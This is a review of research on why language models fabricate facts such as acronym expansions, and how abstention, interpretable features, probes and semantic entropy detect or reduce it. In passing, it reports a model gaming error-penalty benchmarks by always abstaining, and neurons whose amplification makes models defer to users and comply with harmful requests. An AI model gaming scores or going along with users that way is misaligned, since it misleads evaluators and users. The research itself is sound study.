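*I-CALM* (2026) tested prompts that offered 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 70%. According to Moon, models responded much more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Moon suggests that the presence of a reward matters more than its size. That would fit Moon's own results, in which mentioning abstention had a large effect but changing the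 threshold had almost none.

### Could models exploit the rule?

The simplest way to exploit an error penalty is to always abstain. On a hard benchmark with a high threshold, this can outscore every model that tries to answer, as it would have outscored the four frontier models. Kalai and colleagues propose testing each model at several thresholds, including zero. A model that always abstains would earn no points at the zero threshold, where other models earn points for every right answer.

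A model may also learn to react to the wording of the rule without weighing its own chance of being right. Moon trained a small model, OLMo 3 7B, to answer or abstain at stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. At 0.75 it answered only 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 90%. Testing the model at one threshold with one prompt wouldn't have revealed how fragile its habit of abstaining was.

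This failure isn't universal. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) changed how the training reward varied with the threshold, and got a single model to follow a range of targets. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested in the prompt at the highest target.

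Even a model that follows stated thresholds perfectly might guess as before when nobody states one, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely do. Someone who asks what PGGB stands for doesn't add that a wrong answer loses three points, so the model has to judge how much an error would matter. Testing that judgment would require questions with a hidden penalty suited to the situation, and people would have to agree on the penalty.

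### Can incentives supply the missing knowledge?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a rebuttal of the preprint, argues that better benchmarks can't solve the problem because a language model has no way to detect when its answer lacks grounding. On this view, a model that learns to abstain has only learned another pattern of text, which it reproduces when the context resembles its training examples.

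The SimpleQA results count against the paper's stronger claim, though it is right that a scoring rule can't create knowledge. Without instructions, GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of the questions and got about 43% of those right. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions but gained only 5.8 points of accuracy, so roughly 9% of the extra answers were right. That figure is approximate because the new prompt may also have changed some of the original answers, but the gap between 43% and 9% is too large for a model that was abstaining at random. Something in the model or the question distinguished many of the answers the model could recall from those it would have had to invent.

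## Recognising a name and knowing a fact about it

Whether GPT-5-mini recognises the name in a question could help separate the questions it can answer from those it can't. Researchers have found signs of such recognition inside several models and altered those signs to see how the answers change. But a model can recognise a name without knowing the requested fact.

Suppose a model is asked what MCP stands for. If the acronym never appears in its training data, the model won't recognise it. If the data spells it out often enough, the model learns both the name and its expansion. But the data may contain hundreds of configuration files and release notes that mention "MCP servers", and almost no pages that explain what the letters mean. The model can then connect MCP with servers, tools and databases, but can't recall the expansion.

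The riskiest acronyms are those a model recognises but knows little about. A model that abstains only when it doesn't recognise a name will try to answer. Its partial knowledge also makes a false expansion more convincing, because the expansion suits the subject and the sentences around it may be accurate. An acronym can also have several meanings. MCP is a medical abbreviation for a finger joint, so the letters could be familiar to a model that has never learned about the Model Context Protocol.

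### What a sparse autoencoder does

At every layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to break these lists into more meaningful features:

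1. It multiplies the list by learned weights to get a score for each feature. It has many more features than the list has numbers.
2. It sets every score below a learned threshold to zero, which leaves only a few features active.
3. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed list of 2,304 numbers. The autoencoder multiplies the direction of each active feature by its score, then adds the results and a constant to rebuild the original list.
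4. Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Here x is the original list, x̂ is the rebuilt list, and λ sets the penalty for using more features. The first term keeps the rebuilt list accurate. The second pushes the autoencoder to describe each list with few features, which makes the features easier to interpret.

Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and label it, for example as "unknown name". The label is only an interpretation, so they test it by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs.

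### Features for known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to whether a name is familiar. The team took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had models complete facts about them, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The team discarded the rest, which probably included many half-familiar names.

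The team scored each feature by the difference between the shares of known and unknown names that activated it. They chose the features that best separated known from unknown names across all four kinds of name. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to *12 Angry Men* and another to "20 Angry Men", which doesn't exist. The best features were in the middle layers, and the team found similar ones in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

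The two features don't separate names perfectly. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested them on 800 names held back from the original search. The known-name feature correctly ranked a random pair of one known and one unknown name 87% of the time, and the unknown-name feature did so 75% of the time. In the original study, the unknown-name feature responded to only 53% of 283 songs released after Gemma 2 2B's training data ended.

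Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, it declined some of them. Adding the unknown-name direction, at about twice the usual size of the activations, made it decline nearly all of them. The same change also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction made it decline only slightly fewer questions overall, but led it to invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had declined to discuss without steering.

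The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features affected whether the chat model declined to answer. The team takes this as evidence that post-training reuses a signal from pretraining. They also edited the weights so that no part of the model could write the unknown-name direction, and the model declined far less often.

Stronger steering didn't always produce more caution. Without steering, Gemma gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player it had no knowledge of. At moderate strengths it replied that it had no information about him, but at a higher strength it described him as a professional soccer player. The effects were also weaker in the two larger models. In Llama, adding the known-name direction didn't reduce abstention.

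The features may influence recall as well as abstention. The team identified attention heads in Gemma 2 2B that retrieve facts about a name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two of these heads promoted words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". The fact-retrieving heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-name direction lowered their attention to known names, and adding the known-name direction raised their attention to unknown ones. If a model wrongly treats a name as known, these heads may therefore attend to it as if there were facts to retrieve. The evidence from Gemma 2 9B is weaker. Of ten randomly chosen features, only one lowered attention significantly less than the model's best unknown-name feature did.

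### Abstaining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used the tracing method that Ameisen and colleagues applied to acronyms. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it had no definite record of him.

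The team traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features active in almost any chat turn these on, so the model tends to abstain by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for the athlete activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

Most of the team's interventions supported this account. When they activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, and in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, the model sometimes gave one-word answers such as "Hypothetical".

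The case closest to a half-familiar acronym involves Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Asked for one of his papers, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Several known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy. When the team suppressed them strongly, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined to answer.

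Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to publish. The method traces a substitute model, so they had to check the results in the real one. They therefore present the cases as proof that these mechanisms exist, without estimating how often the mechanisms operate. Some results didn't fit their explanation. Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

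### Fabrication as a misfire of recognition

These two studies suggest an explanation for why models fabricate facts about half-familiar names:

1. A chat model tends to abstain unless something in the question counteracts this tendency.
2. Features for familiar names and topics suppress the tendency.
3. A familiar name can activate those features even if the model never learned the requested fact.
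4. Once the tendency is suppressed, the model gives an answer that suits the name and the question.

So a model that has often seen MCP without its expansion would recognise the acronym and, instead of abstaining, invent an expansion that fits the letters and the topic.

The direct evidence for this sequence comes from a few prompts about people. Ferrando and colleagues also ran their features on sentences with invented technical names, such as the "Vexnor device" and "Quixium alloy", and concluded that the features are very general, but these examples were illustrations rather than measurements. Neither study asked a model to expand an acronym. Later work supports some of the premises better than others.

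### Models that answer by default

The first premise isn't true of every chat model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema to Qwen3-1.7B. The model declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. It never declined any of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong Best Actor winner for the 1968 Oscars. The award is familiar, but the model either hadn't learned who won that year or couldn't recall it.

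Kazei found no single feature for fabrication in this model. Fabrication looked like the model's ordinary attempt to answer, with the fact missing. If so, the model may have no strong tendency to abstain that recognising a name could switch off, and better recognition wouldn't by itself make it decline to answer.

Kazei also steered the model towards declining to answer. The model then almost always opened with words typical of a refusal, but in about two-thirds of these cases it went on to answer anyway. Forcing it to start with the same words, without changing its activations, worked equally well. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into fabrications but left correct answers intact. The direction seems to control how an answer begins rather than which facts the model can recall.

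The third premise, that a model can recognise a name while knowing little about it, has more support. For *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka collected 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, sorted them into ten groups by popularity, and added 240 invented names. He then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell real names from invented ones before the model answered.

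Qwen3-14B's activations separated real names from invented ones, but its answers were mostly wrong. Even for the most popular tenth of the real names, a judge marked only 16% of its answers correct, and the model didn't decline to answer. Its familiarity score hardly rose with popularity (a correlation of 0.11). For Bielik-11B, a model built for Polish, the correlation was 0.57, and the share of correct answers rose from 6% for the least popular names to 68% for the most popular. A signal that a name is real can therefore be a nearly useless guide to whether the model knows anything about it.

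More training on relevant text may make the signal finer. The correlation was 0.10 for Mistral-NeMo 12B and 0.28 for a version trained further on Polish text. Training on a technical field might do the same for that field's names, although Brzezinka didn't test this. Judging by the medical and legal models in PhantomBench, such training wouldn't necessarily make a model abstain more.

Only one of Brzezinka's twelve models, Gemma-4-12B, declined to answer questions without steering. Adding or subtracting a familiarity direction in its activations raised its abstention on well-known names from 24% to 100%, or cut it on unknown names from 73% to zero. The other models also had a familiarity signal, but no abstention behaviour for it to control. So whether a model abstains depends on its post-training as well as on what it recognises.

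### Steering and normal operation

Steering shows that a feature can change a model's behaviour, but not that the feature normally does so. A large enough change to the feature may activate parts of the model that small, natural changes never reach. Che and Li tested whether the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B normally affects behaviour by setting it to values it takes on ordinary questions. They used 400 questions about unknown names for each comparison.

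| Change to the unknown-name feature | Change in abstention (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Original steering, from the name to the end of the prompt | +46.0 |
| Value that steering produces, at the name's last token only | +12.0 |
| High but natural value, at the name's last token only | +1.5 |

The 95% interval for the natural value runs from −1.2 to 4.2 points, so the true effect could be zero. In another test, Che and Li swapped feature values between matched questions about known and unknown names. Gemma abstained 28 percentage points more often on the unknown names. Setting the unknown-name feature in the known-name questions to its usual value for unknown names reproduced only 12% of that difference. The test used only 148 pairs, and this effect could also be zero.

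This weakens the second premise but doesn't refute it. Che and Li changed the feature at a single token, so the rest of the model may have compensated. In a control experiment on a different kind of refusal, removing a direction at one point in the model lowered the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, but removing it at every layer and token lowered the rate by 45. Ferrando and colleagues' edit to the weights also acted throughout the model, which may be why its effect was so large.

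A broader measure of familiarity had a larger effect on abstention. Che and Li took the difference between a model's average activations on known and unknown names, which can combine many features. Giving known names the unknown value on this measure reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention between known and unknown names in Llama 3.1 8B, and 27% in Gemma. Giving unknown names the known value removed 7% of the difference in Llama and 61% in Gemma. So familiarity seems to affect abstention at levels that occur naturally, but the unknown-name feature accounts for little of that effect by itself, and the two models use the information differently.

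One of their experiments compared questions that use an entity's common name with the same questions using a rare alias, sometimes an abbreviation such as "BFP4F" for the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Across 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying all the activations at that point from the common-name question into the alias question recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-name feature's value recovered none.

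The full name must therefore activate something more specific than general familiarity, perhaps the facts about the game itself. This suggests that an acronym can also be half-familiar when a model has learned a fact under the full name but can't retrieve it from the letters.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found an even wider gap between detecting an unknown name and declining to answer. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe perfectly separated questions about fake entities from questions about real ones. A single feature responded to 88% of the fake entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times didn't change how often the model declined. Ferrando and colleagues steered an earlier feature, so the results don't directly contradict each other. The perfect detection is less impressive because many of the fake entities had obviously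 invented names, such as a country called Norlandia.

The direction that detected fake entities was about 83 degrees from the one that made the model decline, close to the 90 degrees expected for unrelated directions. Turning the first direction 15 degrees towards the second made the model decline 73% of questions about one group of fake entities and 60% about a harder group. It also wrongly declined 1.8% of questions about real entities. The model had the information it needed to abstain on most of the questions about fake entities, but by default it made little use of that information.

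### Neurons associated with hallucination

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks at neurons, the individual units in a model's own layers, instead of features from a separate autoencoder. The researchers had six open models answer each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. They then trained a classifier to detect the false answers from as few neurons as possible, and it needed less than 0.1% of the model's neurons.

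The classifiers were right about 70% to 84% of the time on new trivia questions and 66% to 76% of the time on biomedical ones. On questions about nonexistent things, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap", five of the six were right 72% to 97% of the time. The sixth, for Llama 3.1 8B, was right 43% of the time, which was worse than a classifier built on randomly chosen neurons.

The team also amplified and suppressed these neurons. When amplified, they generally made models accept false premises, follow misleading passages, abandon correct answers after a user objected, and comply with harmful requests more often. This suggests that the neurons contribute to a general tendency to go along with the user. Fabrication might then come partly from a strong tendency to answer, whether or not the model recognises the name. The neurons also predicted false answers in the base models,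 so post-training didn't create them.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They could again detect false answers from a handful of neurons, but turning those neurons off lowered accuracy only slightly, by 2.4 percentage points for Gemma on trivia and 0.9 for MedGemma on biomedical questions. If the neurons mainly caused hallucination, accuracy should not have fallen.

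The method's choice of neurons also seems partly arbitrary. Of the 22 neurons that the team found in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 closely tracked other neurons that the classifier had left out, and none was selected for all three sets. The classifier probably picks a few neurons from a much larger pattern of activity.

That pattern may differ between fields. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested classifiers on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral reasoning and weaknesses in code, using five open models. Within one field, a classifier ranked a random pair of one true and one false answer correctly 78% of the time. In a different field, this fell to 56%, close to guessing. Cavus and colleagues found much better transfer from trivia to biomedical questions, at 87%, probably because both of their sets ask for short facts, while judging code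 or a moral question takes other skills. Acronym expansions are also short facts, so a classifier trained on trivia might work for them, but none of these studies tested this.

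## Reading uncertainty from a model's states and answers

A model can recognise a name and still get the fact wrong, so a useful warning must assess the answer as well as the name. Researchers have tried to detect wrong answers using the probability of the answer's tokens, the consistency of the answer when the question is repeated, the model's stated confidence, and probes of its activations.

Researchers usually evaluate an uncertainty signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

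### Token probability

The signal that needs the least extra computation is the probability of each token, which the model already calculates. If no first word of an expansion is much more probable than the others, a program checking these probabilities could flag "Multi" as uncertain. But later words can be easy to predict from earlier ones. "Persistence" might get a high probability after "Multi-Client", and an average over the whole answer would then hide the first word's low probability.

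Low probability can also arise because an answer can be worded in several ways. A model that has learned an expansion well may still split its probability between "MCP stands for" and "The acronym means".

More seriously, false answers can have high probability. *PARALLAX* (2026), a retest of published detection methods, found that token probabilities barely distinguished false answers from sound ones. The AUROC was 0.54 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and 0.51 on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents.

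Trivia questions are much easier. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 for Llama 3.3 70B. Acronym questions are just as short, so token probability may work well for them when no single expansion dominates. If one wrong expansion dominates, the case is more like a common misconception.

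### Semantic entropy

Asking the same question several times can also reveal uncertainty. The software picks tokens partly at random, so a model with no firm answer tends to give different answers. The simplest version uses two answers, as in the double-checking method that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA. Comparing the exact words doesn't work well, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing.

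Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published a solution in *Nature*, building on a 2023 paper by three of the team. It has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model judges this.
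3. Add up the probability of each group, p, and compute −Σ p ln p over the groups. The result is the semantic entropy, in units called nats.

If the token probabilities aren't available, p can be each group's share of the ten answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version works about as well.

Suppose a model expands MCP ten times. It gives "Multi-Client Persistence" four times, "Managed Connection Pool" three times, "Model Context Protocol" twice and "Multi-Cluster Proxy" once. The semantic entropy is:

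−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28 nats

For ten samples, the score ranges from 0, when all the expansions are identical, to ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, when they are all different. Each question gets a single score, which doesn't identify the right answer. In this example, the right answer is in the third-largest group.

The entropy also depends on how the second model groups the answers. If two of the four "Multi-Client Persistence" answers ended in "Layer" and the second model put them in a separate group, the entropy would rise from 1.28 to 1.56 nats, although the first model's uncertainty would be the same. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar false alarm. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year, and the method treated this as uncertainty. Acronyms with several real meanings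 would cause false alarms too. A model that answered half the time with the protocol and half the time with the finger joint would get a score of 0.69.

The team tested semantic entropy on six open models from 2023, using five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and school mathematics. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a probe on the model's final activations. Unlike semantic entropy, the probe needs training, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions.

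### Errors that don't vary

If all ten answers are "Multi-Client Persistence", the semantic entropy is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for errors that are arbitrary as well as wrong. In their example, a model asked about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They acknowledge that the method doesn't help with consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data.

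A model may invent the same expansion repeatedly because it read it somewhere, or because the initials and the topic point strongly to one phrase. The sampling settings can also produce this consistency. Software that always picks the most likely token will return the same expansion every time, even if the model gave another token almost the same probability. Farquhar and colleagues therefore sampled with the usual amount of randomness.

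In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that models gave some false answers with high certainty even though tests showed that they had the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) found such errors in larger models and in chat models too, and showed that they were too consistent to be noise. Checking token probabilities or repeated samples would not detect these errors.

Rewording a question can catch some errors that repeating it misses. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put each question to a model in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings. They called a confident error a semantic illusion if any version produced the right answer, and a confabulation if none did. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" differently, and their usage includes the sotorasib error. Under Kim and colleagues' definitions,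 that error is a semantic illusion because the right answer sometimes appears.

About ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels. But the test can count a lucky guess as knowledge. A model with a 5% chance of guessing an expansion on each attempt has a 79% chance of getting it right at least once in 30 independent attempts.

Kim and colleagues retested 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucination on two models. The detection methods gave higher risk scores to answers in which the model admitted doubt than to confident errors. A detector can therefore score well mostly by flagging answers like "I'm not sure, but maybe", which already warn the reader. They also found that only 35% of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title defined it as a confident or plausible error.

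Comparing the meanings of several answers worked best for semantic illusions, and activations worked best for errors that no rewording corrected. An error on an expansion the model never learned would usually be of the second kind. Its semantic entropy might still be high, though, because the model can give a different wrong expansion each time.

### Predicting an error before the answer

A probe can predict the risk of hallucination before the model writes anything. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on the activations of Llama 2 7B at the last token of the user's request. Its predictions of whether the answer would be a hallucination were 84% accurate on average across 15 kinds of task. Each prediction took 0.05 seconds, while writing an answer took more than three seconds.

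The 84% is probably higher than a real user would see. Ji and colleagues labelled the answers with three automatic measures, mostly by comparing them with a reference answer, and left out those on which the measures disagreed, including many borderline answers. The probe also transferred poorly between tasks. Its accuracy was 73% on new kinds of question answering, but only 65% when the team trained it on question answering and tested it on translation, and 38% when they did the reverse.

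Ji and colleagues also trained the probe to recognise whether Llama had seen a news story in training, using BBC headlines from 2020 and 2024. It was right 80% of the time. The two sets were similar in length and overall meaning, but headlines from different years mention different people and events, so the probe may have learned to recognise the period rather than whether Llama had seen the story.

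### Flagging invented names as they appear

A long answer about an unfamiliar acronym can mix real and invented names, and one score for the whole answer doesn't show which are which. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to score each token as the model writes it. A system could then highlight the invented "Multi-Client Persistence" but not the real "Supabase".

To collect training data for the probes, the team asked models for long, detailed answers about science, famous people, court cases and published research. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the names, dates and citations in each answer, searched the web for each one, and labelled it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The team counted the last two groups as hallucinated.

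The labels contain many errors. A human who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In another test, the team planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia. The labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

The simplest probe multiplies the activations at each token by learned weights and converts the total into a probability. A name or date gets the score of its riskiest token, because often only part of it is wrong, such as the last two digits of a year. A stronger version also trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights inside the model.

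The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact contains general questions that call for long answers, and HealthBench contains medical questions that the team left out of the training data.

| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA adapter | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

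Semantic entropy is at a disadvantage in the first two columns, because the team had to adapt it from single questions to long answers. The probes also had an advantage on trivia, since their training data included trivia questions. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the simple probe scored 0.92 on trivia, almost the same as semantic entropy and slightly below token entropy. For a single question about an acronym, a simple probe may therefore add little to signals that take less effort to obtain.

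Even the best probes make many mistakes. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the real names, the LoRA version finds about 70% of the invented ones in long answers. In an answer with 40 real names and 10 invented ones, it would flag about seven of the invented names and four of the real ones. Obeso and colleagues don't consider this reliable enough for real products.

The probes generally transferred well between tasks. When tested on trivia, a probe trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 AUROC of one trained on trivia. Transfer from trivia to long answers was weaker, with a probe trained only on trivia scoring about 0.10 below one trained on long answers. Probes trained to find false names also detected wrong answers to math problems, and the LoRA version on the 70B model reached an AUROC of 0.88.

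The LoRA probes also worked on text from other models. The team took five models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families and used each model's probe to check answers written by the others. The AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers.

This last result suggests that the probe works partly by checking facts. When Gemma reads an answer by Llama, Gemma's activations can't contain Llama's uncertainty, but they can reflect whether the name fits what Gemma has learned. That would also explain why detectors based on larger models did better, and why all of them did worse on text written by larger models. A weak detector could misclassify a correct but obscure expansion from a strong model as false. The labels may add to this problem, because they counted a real name as hallucinated if there was too little evidence for it on the web.

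The probes aren't designed to detect false connections between real things. For example, a model might tell a database engineer that MCP stands for "metacarpophalangeal", a real word that names a finger joint but has nothing to do with the question. The labelling system sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, so the probes catch some of these errors.

### Do activations reflect truth or only recall?

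In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) dispute that activations contain a signal of truth. They argue that probes mainly detect whether a model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject. If so, a probe will miss false answers that the model bases on real associations it has learned.

Two false answers illustrate this. A model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", although it has learned nothing about her. It completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but he has strong links to Chicago, and associating him with that city gives the right answer to other questions about him.

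The team had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences built from Wikidata. For each false answer, they blocked the attention that carries information from the subject's name to the later words and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called the answer an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated one if it was smaller. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

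Associated hallucinations resembled correct answers at each stage of processing:

- **The subject's name.** Its activations were about as strong as for correct answers. For unassociated hallucinations they were up to about 5% weaker.
- **The flow of information.** In the middle layers, the name contributed strongly to the position where the model writes its answer. The contribution was much weaker for unassociated hallucinations.
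- **The point of answering.** By layer 25, activations for different subjects had spread apart, with an average similarity of about 0.2 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Unassociated hallucinations stayed closer together, at about 0.5, probably because the wording of the question shaped them more than the subject did.

The second similarity partly results from the method, because the team used attention from the subject's name to sort the answers, as they acknowledge. As a separate check, they disturbed the activations at the subject's name or at the last word without blocking attention. This also had similar effects on correct answers and associated hallucinations.

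They then tested how well different signals could separate each kind of hallucination from correct answers. The table gives AUROC.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
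| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The answer's probability did not help detect associated hallucinations, and the best probe was only moderately better. Methods based on repeated answers also detected them poorly.

The shares of the two kinds of error also varied with the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For the most popular subjects, the shares were 34% and 14%. Probes detect unassociated hallucinations well but often miss associated ones, which on these figures make up about 1% of errors about the least popular subjects and nearly a third of errors about the most popular.

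### A plausible expansion in the right field

If the same pattern holds for acronyms, errors about partly familiar ones will be the hardest to detect. A model whose training data mentions MCP only in references to MCP servers might expand it as "Model Control Protocol". Each word is related to what the model has learned about MCP, so the model could produce this answer through much the same internal steps as a correct one. A probe would then detect those associations and give the answer a low risk score.

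If the model has never seen MCP, it can only guess from the letters and the mention of Supabase. "Multi-Client Persistence" would then resemble the Portland answer, and a probe would be more likely to detect it. A wrong expansion from the right field would therefore be harder to detect than one from the wrong field.

Cheang and colleagues' method would need to be changed to test this on acronyms. Blocking attention from "MCP" would also hide the initials, which would alter almost any expansion, including a pure guess, so the test would count many guesses as associated hallucinations. A better version would keep the initials available and remove only what the model has learned about the acronym, which is harder.

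The study's sentences are also simpler than a real question. It tested two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and each had to complete a sentence without reasoning first. A model that reasons first might write down what it associates with MCP and detect that it can't recall the full name, but the study didn't test this.

### Replies and later tests

Cheang and colleagues' own results allow for some signal of truth, or of something related to it. Their last-token probe scored 0.69 at distinguishing associated hallucinations from correct answers, where chance is 0.5. Obeso and colleagues got higher scores on long answers, but they didn't separate the two kinds of error, so their results don't settle the dispute.

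Results in *PARALLAX*, published in May 2026, show that activations can help detect a false answer even when it looks probable. TruthfulQA's misconceptions resemble associated hallucinations, because the wrong answer often has a strong connection to the question. On these questions, DRIFT, which learns from how activations change between layers, had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.54 for token probabilities. But five other published methods scored near chance on all the datasets, even when retested with their developers' corrected code. One of the five was a probe that predicts semantic entropy without sampling repeated answers.

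*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) also found different internal patterns behind different errors, which supports the view that errors differ in kind. When models repeated misconceptions from TruthfulQA, they retrieved strong associations, but the parts of the model that the study links to evaluation did too little to restrain them. When models answered plain factual questions wrongly, the systems for retrieving facts were active but poorly coordinated. If weak evaluation does mark repeated misconceptions, a probe might learn to detect it, but the study's labels for these parts of the model are interpretations.

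*Contrastive Projection* (2026) also supports the easier half of Cheang and colleagues' claim. It compared a model's activations for a real name and an invented one in the same sentence by subtracting one from the other and translating the difference into words. Compared with the invented mountain Silverhorn, Everest added "Nepal", "Tibet" and "Himalaya". Silverhorn added only numbers in the range of a typical mountain height. The content of the activations could separate confident recall from confident invention, while the entropy of the answer alone couldn't. However, the method needs a matched pair of names, so it can't directly flag a single answer as invented.

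In some technical fields, a detector may not need activations. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, gave two small models descriptions of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses and asked for the matching catalogue numbers. They counted an answer as wrong if it contained a number missing from the catalogues. Adding activations to a detector that already used everything else, including the text, token probabilities and repeated answers, raised its AUROC by only about 0.004. The gain was larger on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, at 0.03 to 0.06.

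The gain was small partly because a detector could do well from the numbers alone. For one of the models, a detector that used only the number had an AUROC of 0.98. The same numbers could appear in both training and test data, so the detector could learn which ones were fake. That would not work for an expansion that nobody has seen before. The test also counted a real number given for the wrong technique as correct, and that may be the kind of error Cheang and colleagues would expect a probe to miss.

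### Stated confidence

Most people using a chat assistant can't see its activations or token probabilities, but they can ask how sure it is. The same model generates that answer, so it can be wrong in the same way as an acronym expansion.

Early models were very poor at judging whether they could answer a request accurately. When Ji and colleagues asked Llama 2 to do this, it answered yes for nearly all the requests it could answer and for many it couldn't. Giving it examples helped only slightly. The probe on the same model's activations was far more accurate, so the activations contained information that the model's yes-or-no answers didn't reflect.

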